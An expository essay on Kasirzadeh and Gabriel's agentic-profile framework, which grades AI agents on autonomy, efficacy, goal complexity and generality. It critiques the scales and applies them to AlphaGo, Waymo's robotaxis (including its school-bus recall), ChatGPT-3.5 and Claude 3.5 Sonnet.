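# Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four-dimension framework for characterizing AI agents

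## The framework and its four scales

Most people use "AI agent" loosely to mean an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions without a person directing each step. An agentic profile describes such a system with four grades, each from 0 to 5, which are not combined into a total score. The grades cover how far the system can act without outside control (autonomy), how much it can change in its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter (efficacy), how intricate its goals are (goal complexity), and how wide a range of tasks it can handle (generality).

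Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind proposed the framework in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, a preprint from April 2025. *Nature* published a revised version, "Agentic profiles for effective AI governance", on 12 August 2026. According to a report on the Chinese news portal Ifeng (凤凰网, *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文*, 2026), the revision keeps the same four dimensions, six grades on each, and the same four example systems. The grades below are from the preprint.

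The word "agent" covers very different systems. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, picks its own moves, and a driverless car picks its own turns. Most definitions count both as agents, and a scale of independence alone would put them fairly close together, although only the car can run somebody over. In their preprint, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also compare a financial system that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions by itself. A regulator who knows only that each is "an agent" knows very little about how closely to watch it. The car industry grades its vehicles on a single scale of driving automation, which works tolerably well when every system on the scale is a car. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt that scale for autonomy and add three more.

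In the preprint, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel characterise AI agents as systems that can take complex, impactful action towards goals, in more than one domain and "with limited external control". The control normally comes from a principal, the person, group or other system that directs the agent. An agent in this sense doesn't need anything like a human mind. A robot can cross a room and work there without beliefs about the room that resemble ours.

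By 凤凰网's account the *Nature* version loosens one phrase, from multiple domains to "one or more". It is a small repair but a needed one. AlphaGo only ever plays Go, so under the preprint's wording one of the authors' own examples wasn't strictly an agent. (They hedge there by speaking of "AI agent or proto-agent".)

### Seven definitions, four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel arrived at the dimensions by comparing seven computer-science definitions of an agent and looking for recurring elements. The oldest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, defines an agent as anything one can regard as sensing its environment and acting on it. In 1997, Franklin and Graesser added that an agent persists over time and has its own agenda. Wooldridge's 1999 definition describes agents as computer systems that act autonomously to meet their designers' objectives.

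The other four date from the era of large language models. Park and colleagues (2023) built simulated people who cook breakfast, form opinions and plan the next day. Huang and colleagues (2024) and Masterman and colleagues (2024) described systems that make a plan and then carry it out. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, described systems whose actions keep contributing to a goal over an extended period, though nobody specified their behaviour in advance.

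Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find autonomy, efficacy and goal-directed behaviour in all seven definitions. They concede that generality is "not an explicit feature of each definition", but include it mainly because of the long-running interest in artificial general intelligence and because an agent's breadth matters for forecasting its impact.

The definitions agree even less than that concession suggests. Russell and Norvig's sentence mentions neither a goal nor independence from anyone, and a thermostat would satisfy it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote the half about acting through effectors as evidence of goals, but it is evidence of efficacy. For high generality, they cite Shavit and colleagues' clause about behaviour nobody specified in advance, yet Shavit and colleagues write in the same section that agenticness is conceptually distinct from the generality of a system's capabilities. Most of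 the seven definitions mention goals, but none grades them by complexity, a step Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present as their own proposal. The better argument for the four dimensions is practical and depends on whether they separate systems that need different treatment.

### The grades

The table describes all six grades of each scale in plain words. "Through people" means a mediated environment, where the agent affects the outside world only when somebody acts on its outputs.

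| Grade | Autonomy (A) | Efficacy (E) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Observes and changes nothing | Has no goal, so is no agent | Can do no task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates one task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Constrained impact in a simulation | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to close neighbours |
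| 2 | Automates a range of tasks; the principal stays engaged and ready to take over | Constrained impact through people, or intermediate impact in a simulation | One goal that takes a more complicated series of actions | A family of similar tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone; the principal still has a say in critical decisions | Constrained physical impact, intermediate impact through people, or comprehensive impact in a simulation | A complex goal split into subgoals, each pursued fairly directly | Several domains that call for different abilities, such as language, logic and creative work |
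| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees it outside them | Intermediate physical impact, or comprehensive impact through people | Many subgoals, some hard in themselves, which the agent must balance and put in order | Most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Does all tasks with no oversight or control | Comprehensive physical impact | All of the above, plus open-ended creation of its own goals and interpretation of vague ones | Every human cognitive task in every domain |

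The autonomy scale mixes two measurements, the share of tasks a system can do and the role the principal still plays. A system that does its only job alone fits both A.1, "a single automated task", and A.5, because that job is every task it has. A grader has to divide the job into parts before the scale can be applied sensibly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call full autonomy, the top of the scale, undesirable unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are both aligned and significantly limited.

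Lassiter and Bent (2026) raise a different worry in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of methods for evaluating agents. Scales of this kind rely on what a system is capable of, whereas Feng and colleagues (2025) treat autonomy as a designer's choice. A very capable model can still stop for approval at every step. The preprint's grades describe what a system "can" do, and it isn't obvious whether such a model should get a high grade for its ability or a low one for how its designers set it up.

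Goal complexity starts from the intuition that switching off a light is easier than finding a life partner or setting the right interest rate for a country. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest several ways to make this more precise. A grader could look at the layers of a plan, from broad strategy through intermediate subgoals to single executable actions. Or the grader could count steps, and compare the length of the tasks a system reliably completes with what they demand of people. Goals also get harder when they involve trade-offs, as with a drone that must search as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards, or when they come with a constraint ("achieve X without letting Y happen").

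In footnotes, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer formal measures of goal complexity. One is Kolmogorov complexity, here the length of the shortest description of a goal and the conditions for achieving it. Another uses the complexity classes of computer science, linking GC.1 to P, the problems an algorithm can solve in polynomial time; GC.3 and GC.4 to NP, the problems for which a proposed answer is quick to check; and GC.5 to problems beyond these classes, such as undecidable ones. The classes don't work as a literal measure. Every problem in P is also in NP, so membership in NP can't distinguish GC.3 from GC.1, and no algorithm solves an undecidable problem in general, so no AI system could reach GC.5 by this measure. Only the scale's verbal descriptions are usable, though Lassiter and Bent still print the classes beside the grades in their own table.

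The generality scale starts from a taxonomy by Morris and colleagues, who sort systems into "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want degrees in between. They describe the two lowest working grades in terms of mastering tasks, but G.3 and G.4 in terms of operating successfully, which may or may not be the same standard. Lassiter and Bent object that the framework never defines mastery. They suggest borrowing from behavioural research, where practitioners look at how accurate a performance is and how often the learner repeats it at that level. Without a defined standard, two careful graders could disagree by a full grade about the same chatbot.

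Generality and goal complexity often rise together, but an agent can be high on one and low on the other. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the *Nature* version of the paper gives two examples. A system that manages the world's air traffic could have extremely complex goals in a single field, while a simple household assistant does easy tasks across many parts of life.

### How the efficacy grade comes about

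A grader determines an agent's efficacy by making two judgements and looking up the result in a matrix. For the other three scales, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead describe each grade individually.

The first judgement is how much the agent can change in its environment. At the lowest level, it can only observe. An agent with constrained impact (the preprint also calls this "minor" impact) has few actions, or actions with only local, temporary effects. An agent with intermediate impact can make substantial, lasting changes across several parts of the environment. An agent with comprehensive impact has almost full control.

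A footnote connects these levels to empowerment, a quantity Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005 to measure how far an agent's actions can influence what its sensors later detect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a scale from 0 to 1, with constrained impact below 0.33, intermediate impact from 0.33 to 0.67, and comprehensive impact above 0.67. Mere observation is near zero. They give no reason for dividing the scale into thirds. Empowerment does not measure whether the things an agent can influence matter to anybody, so a second judgement is necessary.

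That one concerns the kind of environment. Simulated environments have strict boundaries, and the operator can often reset them. In mediated environments a person has to interpret the agent's output, decide, or act before anything happens outside. In physical environments the agent moves or alters material things directly, and some of what it does is irreversible. Combining the two judgements gives this matrix:

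| Environment | Agent only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated (through people) | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give no formula for the twelve cells, but a simple one fits them all. An agent that only observes gets 0. Any other agent gets the sum of its impact score (1, 2 or 3) and its environment score (0, 1 or 2).

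The preprint describes two medical systems, one that suggests diagnoses for a physician to review and one that treats patients directly through connected devices. Both could use the same model. If both have intermediate impact, because treatment changes a patient's condition in a lasting way, each scores 2 for impact. The first system works through a doctor, which adds 1 for a grade of E.3. The second acts directly on the patient's body, which adds 2 for a grade of E.4.

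When the scores are added, one step of control counts the same as one step of environment everywhere in the grid. Three quite different agents therefore share E.3: a robot with a small range of movements, an adviser with substantial influence over what people decide, and a program with complete control of a simulation. The program's grade seems too high. If the simulation really is sealed, controlling it hurts nobody, and multiplying control by stakes would give a grade at or near zero.

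Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't defend the equal weights. They describe the grades as heuristics for use before deployment and say that the relative weights of the three environments may need adjusting from case to case. They list speed of action, scale and reversibility as possible additions. 凤凰网's description of the *Nature* matrix doesn't quite match the preprint. It says that intermediate control in a physical environment may be level with high control in a simulated one, whereas the preprint grades them E.4 and E.3 respectively. Either a cell changed between the two versions or the reporter paraphrased loosely.

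The list of environments is also incomplete. The trading system that executes its own orders acts on a real market with no person in between, and it touches no material object. Its environment is therefore not simulated, mediated or physical as the preprint defines those terms. The list leaves out much of what software agents do for the same reason.

### Earlier accounts and uptake

Before Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, Shavit and colleagues had argued that no clear line separates agents from other AI systems, and had divided "agenticness" into four components: goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability to the unexpected, and independent execution. Breadth isn't a separate component, but it counts toward two of them. Goal complexity includes how wide a range of goals a system can achieve, and environmental complexity is higher for a program that plays every board game than for one that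 plays only chess. The two frameworks differ more over physical action. Shavit and colleagues don't tie agenticness to physicality, and they hold that many digital systems have more of it than most robots, though a body can raise an agentic system's risks and opportunities. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix, moving from a simulation to the physical world raises a system's efficacy by two grades.

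The closest related framework comes from philosophy. Dung's (2025) *Understanding Artificial Agency* proposes an "agency profile" for making fine-grained comparisons between artificial agents. It has five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning, and intentionality, which means acting for reasons. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also use autonomy and efficacy, but they define efficacy differently. Dung counts only what a system does without people as intermediaries, so a language model that merely outputs text lacks even minimal efficacy, while a videogame AI has a little because it acts on its virtual world unaided. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rank those two the other way round because they measure what is at stake for people. At equal impact, they score an agent that works through people one grade above an agent in a simulation.

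Dung also gives a condition, which the preprint lacks, for calling one system more agentic than another overall. The first system must be at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. If each system is higher on some dimension, they can only be compared dimension by dimension. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wrongly list Dung among those who think an agent must act with intention. Dung holds that only minimal goal-directedness is necessary, and that bacteria have it.

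In 2026 other researchers began to use the framework, though usually only parts of it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents. It doesn't choose among the many definitions of "agent", but its inclusion criteria follow Kasirzadeh and Gabriel and two other groups. A system must show significant degrees of autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality. The minimum for autonomy uses the preprint's wording for A.3. Goal complexity requires at least three autonomous tool calls, and environmental interaction requires the ability to write to a computer and choose tools. Conversation alone doesn't qualify, so the index is closer to Dung on efficacy than to the matrix. The criteria also turn the graded scales back into a yes-or-no test, though a list of agents needs some cut-off.

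In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) quote the preprint's definition and adopt all four dimensions to describe what a language-model agent is, supplementing them with work by Chan and colleagues. The criteria they applied to some 1,300 benchmark papers come instead from research on public administration, and no benchmark met all of them. Lassiter and Bent reproduce grades 1 to 5 of three scales and leave out efficacy. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of how people assign causal responsibility when an AI system is involved, takes its definition of an agent from the preprint, but its experiments vary only autonomy and hold the other three dimensions fixed.

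## AlphaGo and Waymo: two specialised systems

Two of the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded in the 2025 preprint are specialised: Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the driverless taxis of Alphabet's self-driving company Waymo. The table gives the grades and the authors' reasons for them.

| Scale | AlphaGo | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3: chooses its moves alone, but people start and end games, deal with technical faults and see to tournament protocol | A.4: navigates and reacts in real time alone; people can oversee it remotely, and it may request help in unusual cases |
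| Efficacy | E.1: acts only inside a simulated game, under rules it cannot change | E.4: acts directly on the physical world, with lasting and mostly irreversible effects, but only in transport |
| Goal complexity | GC.2: one goal, the best chance of winning, through a complex sequence of moves | GC.4: safe arrival, with subgoals such as planning a route, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law, while balancing safety, speed and comfort |
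| Generality | G.1: plays Go and nothing else | G.2: handles the bundle of tasks that make up driving and navigation |

Waymo is higher than AlphaGo on all four scales, so on these grades it meets Dung's condition for calling one system more agentic than another overall. Few people would dispute that ordering, but the individual grades are more debatable, including those for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat driving as several tasks, but they count the opening, middle game and endgame of Go as one. A grader who saw driving as a single task would give Waymo G.1 as well. That change would matter little, but the same problem of how to count tasks also affects the autonomy scale, where it matters more.

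### From driving levels to autonomy grades

The autonomy scale derives from J3016, a standard in which the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) sorts vehicles into six levels of driving automation. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. At Level 1, a single system assists the driver. At Level 2, the car combines several automated functions, but the driver has to stay engaged. At Level 3, the car handles everything under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the car still handles everything only under certain conditions, but it doesn't need a driver to step in. At Level 5, it can do this under all conditions.

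Waymo describes its system as Level 4. A car at that level also has to manage its own failures and come to a safe stop by itself, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replace the driver in the SAE levels with a principal and the driving with "tasks", and some levels change meaning in the process. A Level 3 car does all of the driving some of the time, whereas an A.3 agent does most of its tasks while its principal supplies the critical decisions. A.4 is a somewhat weaker claim than Level 4, even for a car, because a Level 4 car that gets into trouble has to reach safety without help, but the principal of an A.4 agent keeps oversight for circumstances the agent can't handle.

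The SAE levels work because driving is one job. "All of the driving" means much the same in every car, an engineer can specify the conditions (these streets, this weather), and it is clear who would have to take over. All of this is vague for an agent with many jobs. Suppose an office agent files expense reports alone, needs approval for payments and is very bad at booking travel. Whether it does "the majority of tasks" depends on whether the grader counts tasks, hours or money. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, object to one-dimensional scales of autonomy on similar grounds. A robot might work well alone on an orderly factory floor but not in a chaotic public space, or it might steer itself but still depend on people for its goals.

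Even for a system as specialised as AlphaGo, the autonomy level depends on which tasks are counted. AlphaGo chooses its moves without advice, so a principal has no critical decisions to make during a game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it A.3 only because they count starting the game, fixing faults and following protocol among its tasks. On the SAE pattern, the task would be playing Go, the condition would be a game in progress, and AlphaGo would clearly be A.4. If supporting tasks count against AlphaGo, they should also count against Waymo, whose cars need people to maintain them.

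### What oversight a Waymo car has

With no driver on board, the live human oversight of a Waymo taxi consists mostly of remote assistance. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the staff neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously. They answer requests for information from the driving software, which can use or reject their answers. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. An exchange typically lasts only seconds, according to a letter from Waymo published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US team that responds to crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car.

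There is no public data on how often the cars request help. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies with self-driving vehicles how often this happens, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

The best public evidence of how the arrangement performs comes from encounters with school buses, which other traffic must not pass while their red lights flash and their stop arms are out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. It was the first known case of a fault that Waymo later reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August had changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do. The cars have features that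 keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses, and after the release a car that was correctly waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

The episode illustrates GC.4 well, the grade for agents whose success depends on balancing subgoals. Staying put for a stop arm and not obstructing a bus are both sensible subgoals, but the software wrongly gave priority to the second. A regulator can infer from a high grade for goal complexity that an agent has such trade-offs to make, but not how well it makes them. The episode also shows a limit of Waymo's efficacy grade, E.4, which describes a single car, while this one software release put the same fault into 3,067 cars.

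NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the formal recall in December. Meanwhile, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating during school pick-up and drop-off times, according to an NHTSA email to the company (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

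In one of the later incidents, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and the NTSB notes that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give "remote monitoring" as one reason for grading Waymo A.4, but the term suggests somewhat more than Waymo provides. Its remote staff wait for a request from the car, so they can't catch a mistake the car fails to detect. The recall report attributes the autumn violations to the software's calculation and doesn't mention remote staff. In January the car did send a request, and a person answered the critical question incorrectly. That episode fits A.3, where the agent relies on its principal for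 critical decisions, better than it fits A.4.

A.4 is probably still the right grade for ordinary driving, since the car steers, brakes and picks its route without help. But A.3 would be the better description if the cars needed advice every few minutes, and the companies don't publish how often they need it. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. That is surely right for a child crossing the road to a school bus, and a grade for the car alone doesn't measure this combined safety.

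### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a rival scale based on the role of the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's developers design it to operate without user involvement. To show that this is separate from capability, they take one imaginary agent, with the same model, tools and computer throughout, and give it the same research question at five levels:

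| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the research, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off |
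| 5 | Observer | The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency stop |

Even a program that can only do calculations can have high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

Lassiter and Bent's objection to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale rests on this argument. The underlying objection still holds, but they go a little too far in counting the scale among those that rely on capability benchmarks. The preprint defines the autonomy grades in words and uses no benchmark to assign them.

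A Waymo taxi with a safety driver behind the wheel is exactly as capable as one running the same software without a driver. If A.4 means that a system can do all of its tasks alone in certain circumstances, both taxis are A.4. Yet the two situations call for different precautions. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that a driverless car needs far more rigorous remote assistance than one with a human backup, and treats this as a difference in the level of autonomy. When NHTSA opened the school-bus investigation, it recorded in its notice that the car had no safety operator on board.

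Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have a good reply, because each of their grades also describes the principal's part. At A.2 the principal "must remain engaged" and be ready to take control at any time. That is a safety driver's job, so the car would be A.2 with the driver and A.4 without. They also write that more autonomy always means less frequent or weaker oversight, which would make little sense if autonomy were only an ability.

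The reply answers the objection that the scale ignores oversight, but the car now fits two grades at once. With the safety driver in place, it matches the first half of the A.4 description and the second half of the A.2 description. The preprint has no rule for choosing between them. A regulator would be better off with two entries, one for what the car can do unaided and one for the supervision it currently has. The first would help in deciding whether the safety driver can leave, and the second in predicting what would happen if the software failed now.

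Feng and colleagues' scale is also hard to apply to this car. They define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which for a taxi is the passenger. The remote assistant made no request and so has no place on the scale, even though the car passed the bus because the assistant answered "No". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's term "principal" is more useful here because it covers anyone who directs or controls the agent.

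Capability still matters when measuring an agent's level on Feng and colleagues' scale. They suggest running the agent on benchmark tasks without help, then gradually adding user involvement until its success rate passes a threshold. The least involvement that suffices determines the level. An incompetent agent designed never to consult anyone would fail the unassisted round and get a lower level than a skilled agent of the same design.

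### How much control AlphaGo has

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo an efficacy grade of E.1. But they credit it with "complete mastery" of its simulated board, and an agent with comprehensive impact in a simulation should get E.3. Empowerment, which they suggest as a measure of impact, ought to help decide between the two grades.

Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later sensor states. Channel capacity is the largest amount of information, in bits, that can pass through a channel when the sender chooses the inputs as well as possible. Here the action is the input and the later sensor state is the output:

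Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

A is the action, S is the later sensor state, and p(a) gives the probability that the agent picks each action. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the sensor state. If an agent has n actions and each reliably produces a different sensor state, its empowerment is log₂ n bits.

Wilson and colleagues calculate empowerment in a small maze where an agent can go left, go right or visit a cue. One arm holds cheese and the other a shock, and the agent can't leave an arm once it enters. The cheese is equally likely to be in either arm, and the cue reveals which. At the start, left and right offer the same chances of cheese and shock, so they count as one action. That leaves two distinguishable options, and empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Inside an arm, every action leads to the same observation, so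 empowerment is 0 bits. After the agent visits the cue, all three actions have different predictable results, and empowerment rises to log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits.

Empowerment measured in bits can exceed 1, which contradicts the preprint, where Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put it on a scale from 0 to 1 divided into thirds. Dividing by the maximum for the number of actions the agent has would keep it within that range, and the three situations in the maze would get reasonable-looking scores of 0.63, 0 and 1. But a device that can only switch a lamp on or off would then count as having comprehensive impact, because its two actions have two distinguishable results, giving it 1 bit out of a possible 1.

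AlphaGo would get the same score. The empty board has 361 points, and a stone on each produces a different position. Ignoring the option to pass, empowerment at the first move is therefore log₂ 361, or about 8.5 bits. That is the maximum for 361 actions, so the ratio is 1, which means comprehensive impact and a grade of E.3. A beginner who places stones at random has the same 8.5 bits, because the formula measures what a player could do, regardless of skill.

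Wilson and colleagues also describe "actual" empowerment, which counts only what an agent would do given its preferences. A footballer in front of an open goal could kick the ball anywhere, but will only kick it into the goal. By this version, an AlphaGo that always played its preferred move would have no empowerment. The same program can therefore get the highest score or the lowest depending on the version used, so the measure can't support cut-offs at thirds.

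Without the formula, the case for E.1 rests on AlphaGo's inability to change the rules of Go or to affect anything except the result of a game. The argument about rules would also rule out comprehensive impact in the physical world, since no robot can change the laws of physics, yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow for such impact. They also define an agent's capability within an environment as its control over outcomes, and AlphaGo controls the outcome of a game of Go very well. One could argue for intermediate impact and E.2 because an opponent places half the stones, but E.1 is hard to justify by the preprint's own definitions.

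E.1 is clearly a more sensible description of the danger than E.3, though. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel seem to have graded AlphaGo by how little its environment matters, but the matrix already accounts for that by giving simulations their own column, so AlphaGo's harmlessness counts twice.

### Whether winning at Go is a simple goal

AlphaGo's GC.2 rating is hard to reconcile with the complexity classes in the preprint's footnotes (P for GC.1, NP for GC.3 and GC.4). These classes apply to problems of unlimited size, so the relevant problem is Go on a board of n by n points. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that deciding who wins from a given position under Japanese rules is EXPTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Such problems are provably outside P, and complexity theorists generally expect them to be outside NP too. By the footnotes' classes, AlphaGo's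 goal should therefore rank above GC.4.

AlphaGo, however, plays on a fixed board of 361 points. The number of positions is finite, so in principle a gigantic table could list the right move for each. Looking up a move in a fixed table takes constant time, which puts the game in P and AlphaGo at GC.1. Neither an arbitrary nor a fixed board size gives GC.2. In any case, AlphaGo plays extremely well without guaranteeing perfect moves, while complexity classes describe the resources needed to always find the right answer.

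The preprint's main text also supports two different grades for AlphaGo's goal complexity. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a complex goal to a maze with many steps and many choices at each junction, and they cite Go, which has more possible variations than atoms in the universe, as an example. By that standard, GC.2 is a low grade for AlphaGo. They assign it because AlphaGo pursues one unified goal, and the higher grades require an agent to break its goal into subgoals.

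Of the formal measures in the footnotes, Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description, comes closest to the grades Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave for goal complexity. AlphaGo's goal can be described with the rules of Go, which fit on a page, and the word "win". A description of a good taxi ride has to include the traffic code and some account of how much delay a passenger should accept for how much safety. AlphaGo's goal is therefore much less complex than Waymo's by this measure, even though nobody can compute the exact length of the shortest description for either.

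## ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet: what tools change

In the 2025 preprint, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also graded two general-purpose language models. They graded ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022, as a plain chat program. They graded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, with tools that let it control a web browser and call other programs. Newer models have since replaced both, so the grades are only illustrations.

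| Scale | ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.2: answers and solves problems alone within a conversation, but people start each task and check the output | A.3: carries out long sequences of actions without direct supervision |
| Efficacy | E.2: influences what people think and decide, but can't act online or physically without them | E.3: works mainly through people, but can act more directly by operating a computer |
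| Goal complexity | GC.3: responds sensibly to a range of complicated requests | GC.4: coordinates several objectives over longer sequences of action, thanks to stronger reasoning |
| Generality | G.3: retrieves information, advises, translates and does other tasks in different domains | G.3: works in several domains, using language, computer operation and analysis |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade ChatGPT-3.5 at GC.3 for goal complexity, which doesn't fit their own scale. GC.3 requires an agent to break a complex goal into subgoals, yet they write that the model lacks the reasoning to break up complex requests "when goals are sufficiently complex". The model may still be able to split up easy requests, but GC.3 is about complex goals, so GC.2 seems the better grade. Their reason for choosing GC.3 is that the model copes with a range of complicated requests, but this is partly about breadth,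 which the generality grade already covers.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also call ChatGPT-3.5's efficacy "intermediate", but they grade it E.2, which in their matrix means constrained impact through people. Intermediate impact through people would be E.3, the same grade as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They may only mean that E.2 is near the middle of the scale.

The two profiles differ on three scales, and tools explain only part of the difference. The models come from different companies and different years, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute the higher goal complexity to reasoning. Isolating the effect of tools would require grading the same model with and without them, which the preprint does not do.

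### How a profile changes

A profile describes a deployed system, so it can change while the underlying model stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that tools can dramatically increase "efficiency". That isn't one of their four dimensions, but their remarks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggest that tools raise the efficacy grade. Access to outside knowledge can raise goal complexity, because the agent isn't limited to what it learned in training. Reasoning can raise both autonomy and goal complexity, because the agent gets past more obstacles without asking for help. Memory also raises goal complexity, because an agent has to remember a plan to pursue it for weeks.

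Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that mass deployment causes "dramatic spikes in efficacy" when a service has hundreds of millions of users. Their efficacy matrix doesn't capture this, because the number of users isn't an input. A chatbot that gives slightly wrong medical advice gets the same E.2 grade whether ten people or ten million read it. The matrix also leaves out the scale of the Waymo software fault, which reached thousands of cars at once. The simplest fix is to record the number of users or copies next to the grade.

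Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave open the question "When does one agent become a different agent?" They note that software licensing has a similar problem, and they favour regular reappraisal of each deployment. It's better to re-examine a system after any substantial change, whether or not it counts as the same agent. If a new profile meant a new agent, giving a chatbot a payment account would create a new agent even though the model was unchanged. But Waymo's August 2025 release, which made cars drive past school buses, changed none of the four grades, so the faulty software would count as the same agent as before.

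Testers already evaluate a model and the software around it as one unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it runs each model inside a scaffold, which supplies tools and manages the agent's steps, and that it chooses the scaffold after trials on a small set of tasks. The result applies to that combination, so a company that puts the same model in a different scaffold can't assume it will get the same result.

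### Software that acts directly

The trading system that executes its own orders fits none of the preprint's three environment types. Neither do many software agents, such as one that deletes a company's only copy of its files or one that pays invoices through a bank's application programming interface (API), the channel through which one program sends commands to another.

A grader still has to pick the simulated, mediated or physical column. If the invoice-paying agent has intermediate impact, its grade is E.2, E.3 or E.4 respectively, so the same behaviour can receive grades two levels apart.

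Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet at E.3 because it acts "primarily" through people. This grades an agent by what it usually does, but the grade should reflect the most consequential thing it can do on its own. An assistant that drafts ninety-nine emails for approval and then wires money by itself is risky because of the wire transfer.

There is a good case for counting such actions as physical. The preprint distinguishes environments by how long changes last, whether anyone can reverse them, and how they affect others. A payment to a fraudster looks much like a physical action in all three respects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also give controllers of critical infrastructure as an example of E.5, and such a controller may well be software, though it operates pumps and switches.

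Counting every software action as physical would go too far, however. A program that renames files would get at least E.3, the same as a small robot, even if its owner could restore the old names in seconds. A workable rule would treat direct software actions as physical when they affect other people or are hard to undo, and as simulated when the operator can easily restore the previous state. The *Nature* version still seems to have this gap. 凤凰网 reports that it has only three types of environment, although the same report contrasts an agent confined to a game board with one that can call a payment API.

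### Task length as a measure of goal complexity

For task length, one of their suggested measures of goal complexity, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, who timed human experts on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A curve then relates a model's chance of success to the human time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

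Here b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length t at which its chance of success is one half. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025, had a horizon of around 110 minutes.

The measure is fairly close to goal complexity. A long task in METR's sense has steps that depend on each other, which is roughly what GC.4 describes. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. The horizon measures a task's difficulty in human hours, not an agent's autonomy, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

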